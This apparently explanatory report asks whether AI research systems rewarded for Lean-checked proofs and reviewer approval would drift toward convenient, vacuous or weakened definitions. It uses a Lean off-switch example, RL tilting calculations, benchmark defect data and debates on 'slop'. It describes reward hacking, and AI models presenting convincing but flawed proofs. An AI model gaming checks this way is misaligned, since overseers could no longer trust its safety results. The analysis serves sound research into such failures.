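# Whether AI researchers rewarded for proofs and reviewer approval would choose convenient definitions over faithful ones

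## What a formal definition is, and how an AI researcher is rewarded for using one

An AI researcher is an AI system that carries out research, including choosing definitions and proving theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by such systems, about 45% of them with code in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Well-known open problems in mathematics mostly come with definitions that mathematicians settled long ago. But before anyone can prove theorems about a loosely understood concept, such as causation, agency or corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's readiness to accept correction and shutdown), someone has to write a formal definition of it, and every later theorem is about that definition.

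If an AI researcher writes the formal definition itself, and training rewards the researcher for checked proofs and approving reviews, it may come to prefer definitions that make the theorems easy to prove over definitions that fit the concept.

### From a concept to a checked proof

A formal definition states, in mathematics or logic, exactly when something counts as an instance of a concept. The target concept is the informal notion that the definition is meant to capture. A faithful definition agrees with the target concept in the cases that matter for its intended use. A convenient definition makes theorems easier to prove but doesn't match the target concept in some of those cases.

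Corrigibility has already gone through most of the steps, in human hands. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, began with an informal description from 2015 by Soares and colleagues, on which a corrigible agent tolerates attempts to switch it off, does not manipulate its programmers, and keeps its shutdown mechanism working. They then built a model with a handful of variables. *H* is the human's request, with *H* = 0 meaning "shut down". *S* records whether the agent and any agents it has created have in fact shut down, again with 0 for yes. *U* is how well things go for the human. Within this model they defined a "shutdown instructable" agent by three conditions:

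- Obedience: P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If one forces the request to be "shut down", the agent shuts down with certainty.
- Vigilance: the agent's conduct leaves the human certain to request shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has a lower expected value than stopping it.
- Caution: the expected value of *U*, if the agent shuts down, is at least zero. Without this condition an agent could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable.

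They proved from the definition that every shutdown instructable agent has an expected *U* of at least zero. They also listed where the definition differs from the informal concept. For example, an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power can still qualify as shutdown instructable, provided the net effect is good.

The last step is to have a computer check the proof. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's main library, mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can build on. Writing formal proofs used to take a lot of human labor. The proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, for example, took about 20 work-years.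 AI systems now do much of this work through autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. Anthropic's autoformalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days.

A translation can be fluent and still change the meaning. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, therefore distinguish the criterion for a formal expression meaning the same as the informal one from the computable check used in its place in practice. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, try to define sameness of meaning exactly. They take the range of formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing a given sentence, and count a candidate as faithful if it is provably equivalent to nearly all of them. That range is narrow for a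 sentence in number theory, but competent people disagree about what belongs in it for "this agent is corrigible", which leaves much less basis for judging whether a candidate is faithful.

### What a proof checker guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, its kernel (the small core program that checks each step) has confirmed that the stated theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* notes that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the same limit. Everything that comes before the kernel's check, including the wording of the problem and its translation into Lean, needs some other form of checking.

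Lean's developers offer a stricter procedure for proofs from untrusted sources, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and a tool called comparator rebuilds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The Lean Language Reference still lists the assumption that the trusted file contains no human error or misleading presentation of the statement. If an AI researcher wrote the definitions in that file, the procedure would rely on those definitions being faithful without checking that they are.

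A formal statement includes the definitions it depends on, and there can be many. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. As of November 2026, the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

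### The off-switch example

Suppose an AI researcher must say what it is for an agent to be safe, and defines it this way: in every state where someone has pressed the off switch, the agent halts. That sounds reasonable. The researcher also has to supply a model, meaning a list of the states the world can be in. In Lean the whole thing might look like this:

```
inductive State
  | idle
  | working

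def Pressed (_ : State) : Prop := False

def Safe (Halts : State → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ s, Pressed s → Halts s

theorem every_agent_safe (Halts : State → Prop) : Safe Halts :=
  fun _ h => False.elim h
```

The model has two states, and `Pressed` is defined as false in both, which is easy to miss. `Halts` represents an agent by the states in which it stops. The theorem is that every agent is safe, and its one-line proof relies on there being no state in which the switch is pressed. Even an agent that never halts therefore counts as safe. A reader who checked only the definition of `Safe` would miss the fault, which is in the model.

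This is a vacuous statement: it is true only because its conditions are never met. Small changes to the example give other faults.

| Fault | Off-switch version | Can a proof pass the checker? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The model includes a pressed switch, and the theorem still claims that every agent is safe. An agent that keeps working refutes it. | No |
| Vacuous statement | The model includes no pressed switch. | Yes, for every agent |
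| Statement too weak | "Halts" becomes "halts at some later time". An agent that works on for a thousand years qualifies. | Yes, for any agent that stops eventually |
| Different concept | "Halts" becomes "shows nothing on the screen". An agent that works silently qualifies; one that stops and displays "stopped" does not. | Yes, for any silent agent |

The checker only prevents false statements from being proved. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean compiles the statement, but no proof of it can compile.

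*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) illustrates vacuity with the requirement that an acknowledgment must follow every request, which any system satisfies if it never receives a request. The paper cites IBM researchers who reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem somewhere. The same problem arises in definitions of corrigibility. Besides the obedience condition above, Carey and Everitt define a weaker one, P(*S* ≠ 0, *H* = 0) = 0, which covers only requests that occur. Taken alone, that condition holds for an agent that makes sure nobody ever asks it to shut down. The stronger condition prevents an agent from passing this way because it forces the request.

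Weakened statements can appear in otherwise sound work. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with the Lean code released beside it. One lemma in the paper controls *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean version needs *m* + 5. The main theorem still stands because Lean checked it by a different route, but Lean did not check the lemma as printed.

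Even a minus sign can make a formal statement express a different concept. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied exactly from a textbook may change its meaning in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for such hazards, and for vacuity and falsehood, on 13 released versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks. They got 4,833 warnings, of which 398 were mechanically confirmed defects. The versions overlap, so these figures are not error rates, but they make it likely that unfaithful statements occur even when nobody has a reason to want them. This matters because training can only amplify behavior that already occurs occasionally.

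### The two rewards

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. Here, the AI researcher submits a file and earns the reward if Lean accepts the proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, learned to find proofs in Lean this way, using 80 million autoformalized statements for training, according to Nature Asia. AlphaProof's task was to prove statements it was given. An AI researcher that also writes the definition can also earn the reward by changing what needs to be proved.

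Developers sometimes instruct an AI not to choose convenient definitions. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) tells its AI formalizer not to weaken a hypothesis, choose definitions that make the goal vacuously true, or replace the real claim with a weaker corollary. It adds that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem", where `sorry` is Lean's keyword for a missing proof. A reward given only for accepted proofs reverses that ranking, because the dishonest theorem receives full reward while the faithful statement with a gap receives none.

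Reviewer approval comes from a human or AI judge who reads the work, and it may serve as a training reward or only as a way to select which papers to keep. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer, built on a language model, that follows the guidelines of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It scores a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and gives an overall mark from 1 to 10. Measured against real conference decisions, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 69%, against 66% for human reviewers. Agreement with conference decisions doesn't show how often either kind of reviewer would notice a wrong definition. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), the system AI-Scientist-v2 already uses an automated reviewer to improve the papers it generates.

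Reinforcement learning uses either signal to change the system's behavior. The system makes many attempts at a task, the reward scores them, and training adjusts the system's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose an AI researcher asked to define safety occasionally writes, by oversight, a model in which no switch is pressed. Those attempts always end in an accepted proof, while attempts with a fuller model only sometimes do. Training then makes the empty model more frequent, by an amount that depends on the gap between the two success rates. The system need not notice that the model is empty or intend to deceive anyone.

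Reward hacking means scoring well on a training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Some reward hacking exploits software bugs. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a command called `apply?` could report success although the kernel had checked no theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a system trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, but a convenient definition involves no bug to fix, because the proof is valid and the checker is working correctly.

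### The question

This report considers an AI researcher that is given a target concept in words and writes the definition, the model and the theorem itself. If a human fixes the definition beforehand, the researcher can't choose a convenient definition over a faithful one. Training rewards the researcher for accepted proofs, reviewer approval, or both, but doesn't separately reward it for matching the target concept.

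The system "favors" convenient definitions if it produces them more often after this training than before it, given the same concepts and instructions. If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares of its definitions that are convenient before and after training, this means *p*₁ > *p*₀. A rise from 5% to 15% would count, even though most of the definitions would still be faithful. A steady 40% might be worse for the research, but it would not count because the rewards would not have caused it.

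There are three views on this question. The first is that the rewards favor convenient definitions, because these make proofs easier and a poor fit with the original concept doesn't reliably reduce either reward. The second is that faithful definitions still prevail, because reviewers recognize trivial theorems and a definition that fits its concept keeps producing worthwhile results. The third questions whether faithfulness is the right standard, since a good definition may justifiably depart from the concept it started from. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, for example, described explication, which replaces a vague concept with an exact one that serves the same purposes.

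## The argument that these rewards select for convenient definitions

The case that training favors convenient definitions is about selection, so it doesn't require an AI researcher that intends to cheat. It has four premises:

1. The AI researcher chooses the definition.
2. Convenient definitions are easier to prove theorems about.
3. A proof checker accepts a valid proof whether or not the definition is faithful.
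4. Reviewers notice an unfaithful definition only some of the time.

### The case for the premises

Most AI systems for mathematics have worked on problems that people had already stated, which leaves little room for choosing a definition. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) calls this a key limitation, because mathematicians develop theories by defining new concepts as well as by proving things. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) contrasts games and specified theorems, where someone outside the system fixes the reward in advance, with much of the progress in mathematics, which involves finding both the statement and the proof.

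The argument depends on two claims, that loosely understood concepts usually have convenient definitions (ones that are easier to work with) and that an AI researcher will sometimes write one. John Wentworth, who works on the mathematical foundations of AI alignment, gives an example of such a definition in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). An engineer wants a device whose radio emissions leak nothing about its internal signals. One definition of "leaks nothing" is zero correlation between the emissions and the signals. A stricter definition is zero mutual information, meaning that knowing the emissions doesn't change the probabilities of the signals at all. The engineer settles for zero correlation, and an adversary later extracts information using more complicated statistics.

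For example, suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio emits the square of the signal. The correlation between the signal and the emission is zero, because the contributions of −1 and 1 cancel. Yet a listener can always tell whether the signal was 0. The claim "this device leaks nothing" has a one-line proof if leaking nothing means zero correlation, but is false if it means zero mutual information. No matter how good an AI researcher becomes at proofs, it can't earn a reward for proving the claim under the faithful definition.

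The off-switch example showed that Lean accepts proofs about unfaithful definitions. Bastounis and colleagues explain why an AI system might produce them. In the procedure they describe, the system starts from a faithful Lean statement and an informal proof, then revises its Lean version of the proof until Lean accepts it. Success doesn't depend on whether the reasoning stays the same. To illustrate this, they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a correct proof that used the right factors.

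That substitution did not harm the theorem, which was true and which the system could not change. But Bastounis and colleagues warn that an AI could "very easily change the semantics of the translation" to meet the success criterion. An AI researcher that writes its own definitions has more ways to do this, since it can revise the definition as well as the proof. That last point is an inference from their argument, because their example shows only a change of proof.

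Software verification has the same weakness. Suppose someone wants to prove that a Lean translation of a Python program behaves like the original. If the definition of "behaves like" covers only runs that finish, the proof may be much easier, but it leaves out runs that hang. An AI system could also simplify a complicated program before verifying it, and so remove the bugs its user hoped to find.

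Proponents of the argument accept that reviewers sometimes catch these substitutions, but question how often. In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) describe a system that drafts machine learning theory papers under human oversight. They think local correctness can often be checked, but that no single automatic reward can yet reliably score the value of a whole piece of research, so their system relies on intermediate documents, adversarial critique and human judgment. Its automatic checks can confirm that a draft has the required parts and passes internal review thresholds, but not that the science is right. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith also expects problems in evaluating alignment research, even if the AI systems producing it aren't working against their users.

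### An illustrative calculation

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the premises combine. In it, the reward for an attempt is the chance that the AI researcher finds a proof multiplied by the chance that a reviewer approves the result.

| Definition | Chance of a proof | Chance of approval | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Convenient | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

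The reviewers in this example are fairly good, rejecting half of the convenient definitions and only a tenth of the faithful ones. The AI researcher still gets more than four times as much reward from convenient definitions, because it finds a proof eight times as often when it uses them.

How much this gap changes the system depends on the training method. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which helps to preserve useful behavior the model already has. Training then tries to maximize

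Σ π(*a*) *V*(*a*) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀(*a*) is the probability that the starting model makes choice *a*, π(*a*) is the probability after training, and *V*(*a*) is the expected reward for that choice. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)), which is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

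To find the maximum, one sets the derivative with respect to each π(*a*) to zero while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. This gives log π(*a*) = log π₀(*a*) + *V*(*a*)/β + a constant, and so

π(*a*) = π₀(*a*) exp(*V*(*a*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training weights each choice by exp(reward/β). This is a standard result. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves it in this form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the effect as exponentially tilting the starting model by the reward.

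With two choices, training multiplies the odds of a convenient definition by exp(gap/β), where the gap is 0.40 − 0.09 = 0.31. Suppose the starting model writes faithful definitions 90% of the time, so the odds of a convenient one are 1 to 9. At β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by about 22, to about 2.5 to 1, so about 71% of definitions are convenient after training. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 490 and the share is about 98%.

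A stronger penalty reduces this shift but doesn't reverse it. Even at β = 1, the reward raises the share of convenient definitions from 10% to 13%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward a few high-scoring outcomes to maximizing expected reward itself, and finds that the penalty only opposes this pressure. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if β is small enough, any advantage in passing the check outweighs closeness to the starting model. But the formula never reduces the share of faithful definitions to zero, and it can't introduce a choice that the starting model never makes.

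Changing the premises one at a time shows what each contributes. All of these results use β = 0.1 and the same starting model.

| Change to the example | Reward for faithful | Reward for convenient | Convenient share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.09 | 0.40 | 71% |
| A person supplies a faithful definition | 0.09 | No such choice | 0% |
| Proofs are equally hard to find for both | 0.09 | 0.05 | 7% |
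| The checker rejects every convenient definition | 0.09 | 0 | 4% |
| Reviewers reject every convenient definition | 0.09 | 0 | 4% |
| Reviewers can't tell the difference | 0.09 | 0.72 | 98% |

If any one of the four premises fails completely, the share of convenient definitions falls below its starting value of 10%. In this example, the only pressure toward convenient definitions comes from their easier proofs, since the reviewers prefer faithful ones. Adding reviewers to a reward for proofs therefore lowers the convenient share, which would reach about 99% with the proof reward alone.

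Imperfect reviewers can keep faithful definitions in the majority. At β = 0.1, it is enough if they approve fewer than about 39% of convenient definitions instead of 50%. At β = 0.05, the threshold is about 25%. To prevent any rise in the share of convenient definitions, reviewers would have to approve fewer than about 11% of them, whatever the value of β, because only then do convenient definitions earn less reward than faithful ones.

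The calculation's most questionable assumption is that the chances of finding a proof stay fixed during training, because training also makes a system better at proving things. With the other numbers unchanged, faithful definitions would earn more reward than convenient ones once the AI researcher could find proofs for them more than about 44% of the time. Someone who accepts the selection argument can reply that the AI researcher will never reach that rate for some concepts, because the theorem everyone wants is false under a faithful definition, as with the leaking radio. But the AI researcher could then prove a different theorem under the same definition, and the reward would depend on what reviewers value. The formula also describes the best possible outcome for the training objective, which real training may not reach.

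Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a more general result in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change in behavior raises the score on one and lowers it on the other. In one of their examples, a person wants three rooms cleaned but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot then scores better by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms. They proved that if one considers every possible way of behaving, including ways that involve chance, all pairs of reward functions are hackable except trivial ones, such as two that always agree on which behavior is better.

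So a reward for accepted and approved proofs is very unlikely to be safe to increase in every circumstance. But the theorem doesn't show that training will find the harmful behavior, and it depends on considering all possible behaviors. For any finite set of behaviors, nontrivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist.

### Wentworth's argument about slop

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth makes a broader argument about AI systems doing alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He argues that catastrophe is most likely to come from "slop", meaning plausible but poor work, rather than from AI systems that deliberately deceive people. He imagines a lab that asks an early, fairly capable AI how to align a much more powerful one. The answer looks fine at first glance, and the lab can't safely test it by building the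 more powerful system. The lab concludes that it has solved the problem and builds the system anyway.

In one version of Wentworth's story, which is close to the case of convenient definitions, human researchers ask the AI for evidence or a proof that its proposal will work. They get arguments that sound good to them but have "subtle and lethal loopholes". Wentworth argues that this happens because arguments that sound good to a particular group of people are much easier to find than a real solution, so a search comes across them earlier. A definition that reviewers accept and that makes the theorem easy is also likely to come up early in a search. Wentworth presents his account as an extrapolation from how AI labs behave and offers no measurements.

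Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) that he found this plausible and described his own experience with AI models. When he asked them to solve a technical problem, they gave him proofs that looked plausible at first but assumed the conclusion in one of the steps. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he took longer to find the holes in o1's proofs. He concluded that the models strongly tended to give convincing answers rather than correct ones when the two conflicted.

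AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then, and a proof checker rejects circular proofs. Demski wrote that he could ask a later model for a machine-checkable version and count it as a failure if the model couldn't produce one. That would catch faulty steps in a proof, but not a definition or model that makes the theorem trivial, as in the off-switch example. A system under pressure to be convincing could put the flaw in the definition instead of the proof.

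Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that an AI that produces slop is an AI that doesn't work very well. Such a system would presumably fail at building more powerful AI too, so it's unclear why its poor work would be especially dangerous in alignment. Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether a proposed improvement works now, and can train on the result, but its long-term effects are harder to check. He described a developer who thought an AI tool for building whole applications was like magic, but who lost enthusiasm over the next few hours and decided that it worked well mainly on the simple examples people tend to try first.

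This exchange matters for the selection argument because proofs and definitions differ in the same way. Lean can check a proof as soon as the AI researcher submits it. A fault in a definition may appear only when someone applies it to a new case or tries to build on it, which could be long after training has given out the reward. Byrnes's objection is stronger when the AI researcher has to use its own definitions in later work and loses reward if they fail.

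### Mathiness among human researchers

Human researchers have long had reasons to produce mathematics that impresses reviewers. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, Paul Romer (2015) gave the name "mathiness" to a style that mixes words and symbols but leaves "ample room for slippage" between them. One of his examples is a paper by McGrattan and Prescott that adds an input called "location" to a model of production. The word already had precise meanings in other parts of economics, but the new model used completely different equations. Its "location" had no unit of measurement and didn't refer to anything observable. The paper also assumed that a country's supply of location was proportional to its population, and Romer asked whether one more 70-year-old retiree would add as much of it as one more 5-year-old.

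Another of his examples is a convenient choice within the mathematics. Lucas and Moll had a model in which growth settles at a positive rate, but it needed a hard-to-justify assumption about knowledge. They offered an alternative in which new knowledge arrives extremely rarely, and called the two "observationally equivalent". The long-run growth rates match if one lets time run to infinity and then reduces the arrival rate toward zero, but if one takes the limits in the opposite order, growth in the alternative model goes to zero. Economists observe growth at a particular date, so the two models would look very different in practice. Romer and others pointed this out, but Lucas and Moll kept the analysis in the paper, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published it.

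Romer's explanation for why mathiness might spread is close to the selection argument. Mathiness takes little effort to produce, and readers struggle to distinguish it from real mathematical theory. After enough bad experiences, they stop checking the mathematics carefully, which gives authors less reason to get it right. He compares this to a used-car market in which buyers can't identify the bad cars, so eventually only bad cars are for sale. In the calculation above, this would mean that the chance of approval for convenient definitions could rise from 0.5 as more of them circulate and reviewers check less carefully.

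But Romer thought academic politics was the main cause of the examples he described. In *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"*, a post on his website, he called mathiness a symptom of researchers not being committed to reaching agreement through logic and evidence. The economics blogger Noah Smith partly disagreed in *Paul Romer on mathiness* (2015). He thought mathiness was common throughout macroeconomic theory, including in most of its best models, and that their status let famous economists get away with looser arguments. If Smith is right, the examples are weaker evidence for any one cause.

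The evidence from machine learning is more directly about reviewers. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) report that an experienced colleague told Lipton, early in his PhD, that a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewing works, not defending it. Lipton and Steinhardt also criticize "spurious theorems", which make a paper look more authoritative without supporting its main claims. One of their examples is in the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. The paper included a theorem about convex problems, in which any local minimum is also a global one, although it was mainly about non-convex problems. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Another example is a theorem from Steinhardt's own work.

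Lipton and Steinhardt describe papers on fairness in machine learning that use terms from complex legal doctrines, such as "disparate impact", as names for simple equations about a model's predictions. They also note that "reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge for AI and came to refer to accurate predictions on particular datasets, and they warn that redefining an unsolved task as something easier can conceal a lack of progress. This is very close to choosing a convenient definition, although the result in these cases often came from an experiment rather than a theorem.

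They suggest several possible causes, which they acknowledge are speculative, including too few experienced reviewers for the number of papers and overworked reviewers who fall back on checklists. They chose their examples mostly from well-established researchers and their own papers, to avoid singling out junior colleagues. So their paper doesn't show how common these problems are, and neither does Romer's. Neither paper compares researchers who faced different incentives, which would be necessary to show that the incentives caused the behavior.

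These cases support the premise that reviewers sometimes approve work in which the mathematics doesn't match the words. They also suggest that this can happen without any intent to mislead, since Lipton and Steinhardt found examples in their own papers. They are much weaker evidence about how strongly training would affect an AI researcher. Human researchers go through relatively few rounds of review, and they may also care about their reputation or about understanding the subject. Reinforcement learning can score a vast number of attempts, which could make the selection stronger. But developers who notice the problem can change the reward and retrain the system, which a scientific community can't easily do with its members.

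## The argument that faithful definitions would win anyway

Four reasons suggest that an AI researcher would keep writing faithful definitions under these rewards. Many wrong definitions make the theorem false, so the researcher can't prove it and earns nothing. Later theorems can expose a bad definition that the first theorem didn't. Stronger provers have less need for easy definitions. And AI models learn from human mathematics, where people have often settled the definition already. Each reason depends on a condition that is met more often in established mathematics than in work on a concept like corrigibility.

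### Wrong definitions that block the proof

Many wrong definitions make proofs impossible, whereas the selection argument assumes they make proofs easier. One example, from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, is a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. That statement is false, so an AI researcher that made this mistake would get no reward until it corrected it.

The same reasoning applies to the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom proved in Lean. A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the complete list has 26 exceptional cases, called sporadic groups, and 18 infinite families: the cyclic groups whose order is a prime number, the alternating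 groups on five or more symbols, and sixteen families of Lie type. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

The statement has some support even without a careful human check of its definitions. Buzzard thinks the proof by Axiom's system is "by far the strongest evidence" that it is correct. Suppose the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group by mistake. The real Monster would then be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and Lean would not accept a proof of it.

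A proof gives no such protection against a list that includes too much. If "sporadic" meant "simple and not in any of the other families", the theorem would be true and its proof would be very short. A proof of 43 million lines makes such an extreme definition implausible, but one loose definition among the 26 could go unnoticed. Other theorems can reveal this kind of error. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) separately constructs 15 of the sporadic groups and proves that each is simple and has the correct order (number of elements). A definition that admitted groups of different sizes could not pass such a test. To apply these results to Axiom's statement, someone would have to prove that both sets of definitions describe the same groups.

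One mistake in a definition can block some theorems and make others trivial. In *AI Lean definitions*, Asher (2026) started a discussion on Lean's online forum about how well AI can write definitions. Kim Morrison, a participant, gave Claude some lecture notes and asked it to sketch a definition of a reductive group, an object central to the Langlands program in number theory. A second AI model, Codex, reviewed the draft and found that one condition was vacuous, which made every group reductive. Anyone could then prove that a particular group is reductive, even if it isn't. But a theorem that all reductive groups have some property would often be false, because it would have to hold for all the other groups too.

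So this first argument fails for errors that weaken the statement being proved. According to the instructions in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, the "#1 failure mode of autoformalization" is statements that compile and have proofs but are wrong, vacuous or trivial.

Keeping only the statements that have been proved can even lower the share that are faithful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI researcher drafts 1,000 statements, of which 800 are faithful, 150 are false and 50 are too weak. It can prove 10% of the faithful ones, none of the false ones and 80% of the weak ones. That leaves 80 faithful theorems and 40 weak ones, so the faithful share falls from 80% to 67% even though every false statement has been eliminated. If the researcher could prove 90% of the faithful statements and 95% of the weak ones, the faithful share would rise to 94%.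 The classification is closer to this second case, because mathematicians had already proved it on paper. That makes Buzzard's inference reasonable there, but not for a new theorem about a new definition.

### Definitions that later theorems depend on

A convenient definition that makes one theorem easy to prove may make a later one false. In the off-switch example, every agent counts as safe because the model has no state in which the switch is pressed. Suppose a second researcher tries to prove that every safe agent halts in at least one state. This is true in any model that has a state where the switch is pressed, since a safe agent halts in that state. It is false in the original model, because an agent that never halts also counts as safe.

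Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, give an example from a project they led. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists used Lean to check a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze, finishing in July 2022. The theorem is that certain groups, written Extⁱ, are zero for every *i* ≥ 1. Commelin and Topaz point out that malicious contributors could have made the theorem trivial by defining Ext to be zero everywhere. But the team also proved that Ext¹(ℤ/*n*ℤ, ℤ/*n*ℤ) is ℤ/*n*ℤ, the integers modulo *n*. That group has two elements when *n* = 2, so this second result would be impossible to prove if Ext were defined to be zero everywhere.

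An AI researcher that had to build a whole theory on its own definition would therefore lose reward for many kinds of convenient definition. How much it lost would depend on which theorems it had to prove. Matthew Ballard, another participant in the forum discussion, asked what would show that a definition of reductive groups was right. Buzzard chose their classification, which matches connected reductive groups over an algebraically closed field with combinatorial objects called based root data. The vacuous definition would fail this test because it lets in extra groups, and the match doesn't extend to all of them. But Asher remarked that proving the classification would be a lot of work.

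A definition made for a single paper escapes this pressure, and even an important definition can go a long time without much use. In *What is the point of computers?* (2021), Buzzard recounts how he, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot spent eight months and about 16,000 lines of Lean defining perfectoid spaces, the concept that helped win Scholze a Fields Medal. Their only example was the empty space. They couldn't yet formalize any of Scholze's serious theorems about perfectoid spaces, because too many prerequisites were missing. They knew the mathematics well, so the definition may have been right from the start, but at that point very little in Lean would have failed if it had been wrong.

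Reuse may also be uncommon at the research frontier. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), which preserves discussions from Lean's forum, Buzzard describes going through about 250 recent papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and noting the definitions that mathlib lacked. He had hoped that a few would recur often, but none seemed to appear as many as 20 times. This count leaves out the definitions already in mathlib, which probably include the most widely used ones, but an AI researcher also has the least need to write those.

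This argument works only if training rewards a definition's later use. If each attempt ends with one paper, the reward arrives before anyone has built on the definition. Even over a longer project, an AI researcher that chooses its own theorems can avoid the ones that would expose a fault in its definition. With the vacuous definition of safety, it could keep proving that new agents are safe and never try to prove anything about what safe agents do.

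### Stronger provers and fewer shortcuts

AI systems have become much better at formal proof, and Hales lists some of the steps. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. produced a Lean proof of the prime number theorem, with humans guiding the AI whenever it got stuck. In March 2026 it announced an autoformalization of the solution to the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, initially about 500,000 lines long. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September.

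The earlier illustrative calculation gave the AI researcher only a 10% chance of proving the theorem under a faithful definition. The table shows what happens as that chance rises and everything else stays the same, including the reward of 0.40 for convenient definitions and β = 0.1.

| Chance of proving the faithful theorem | Reward for faithful | Convenient share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 71% |
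| 30% | 0.27 | 29% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 6% |
| 70% | 0.63 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.2% |

At 70%, the gap in reward is 0.40 − 0.63 = −0.23, so training multiplies the odds of a convenient definition by exp(−2.3), or about 0.1. Training now reduces the share of convenient definitions from 10% to about 1%, with no change to the reward itself.

A stronger prover would presumably also do better with convenient definitions. If it proved the theorems that use them every time, convenient definitions would earn 0.50, and their share would still be only about 3%. The result depends much more on the reviewers, because better proving reduces the advantage of convenient definitions but only the reviewers give faithful ones an advantage. If reviewers approved 90% of both kinds, convenient definitions would earn 0.72 (with their original 80% chance of a proof) against 0.63 for faithful ones, and the convenient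 share would rise to about 21%.

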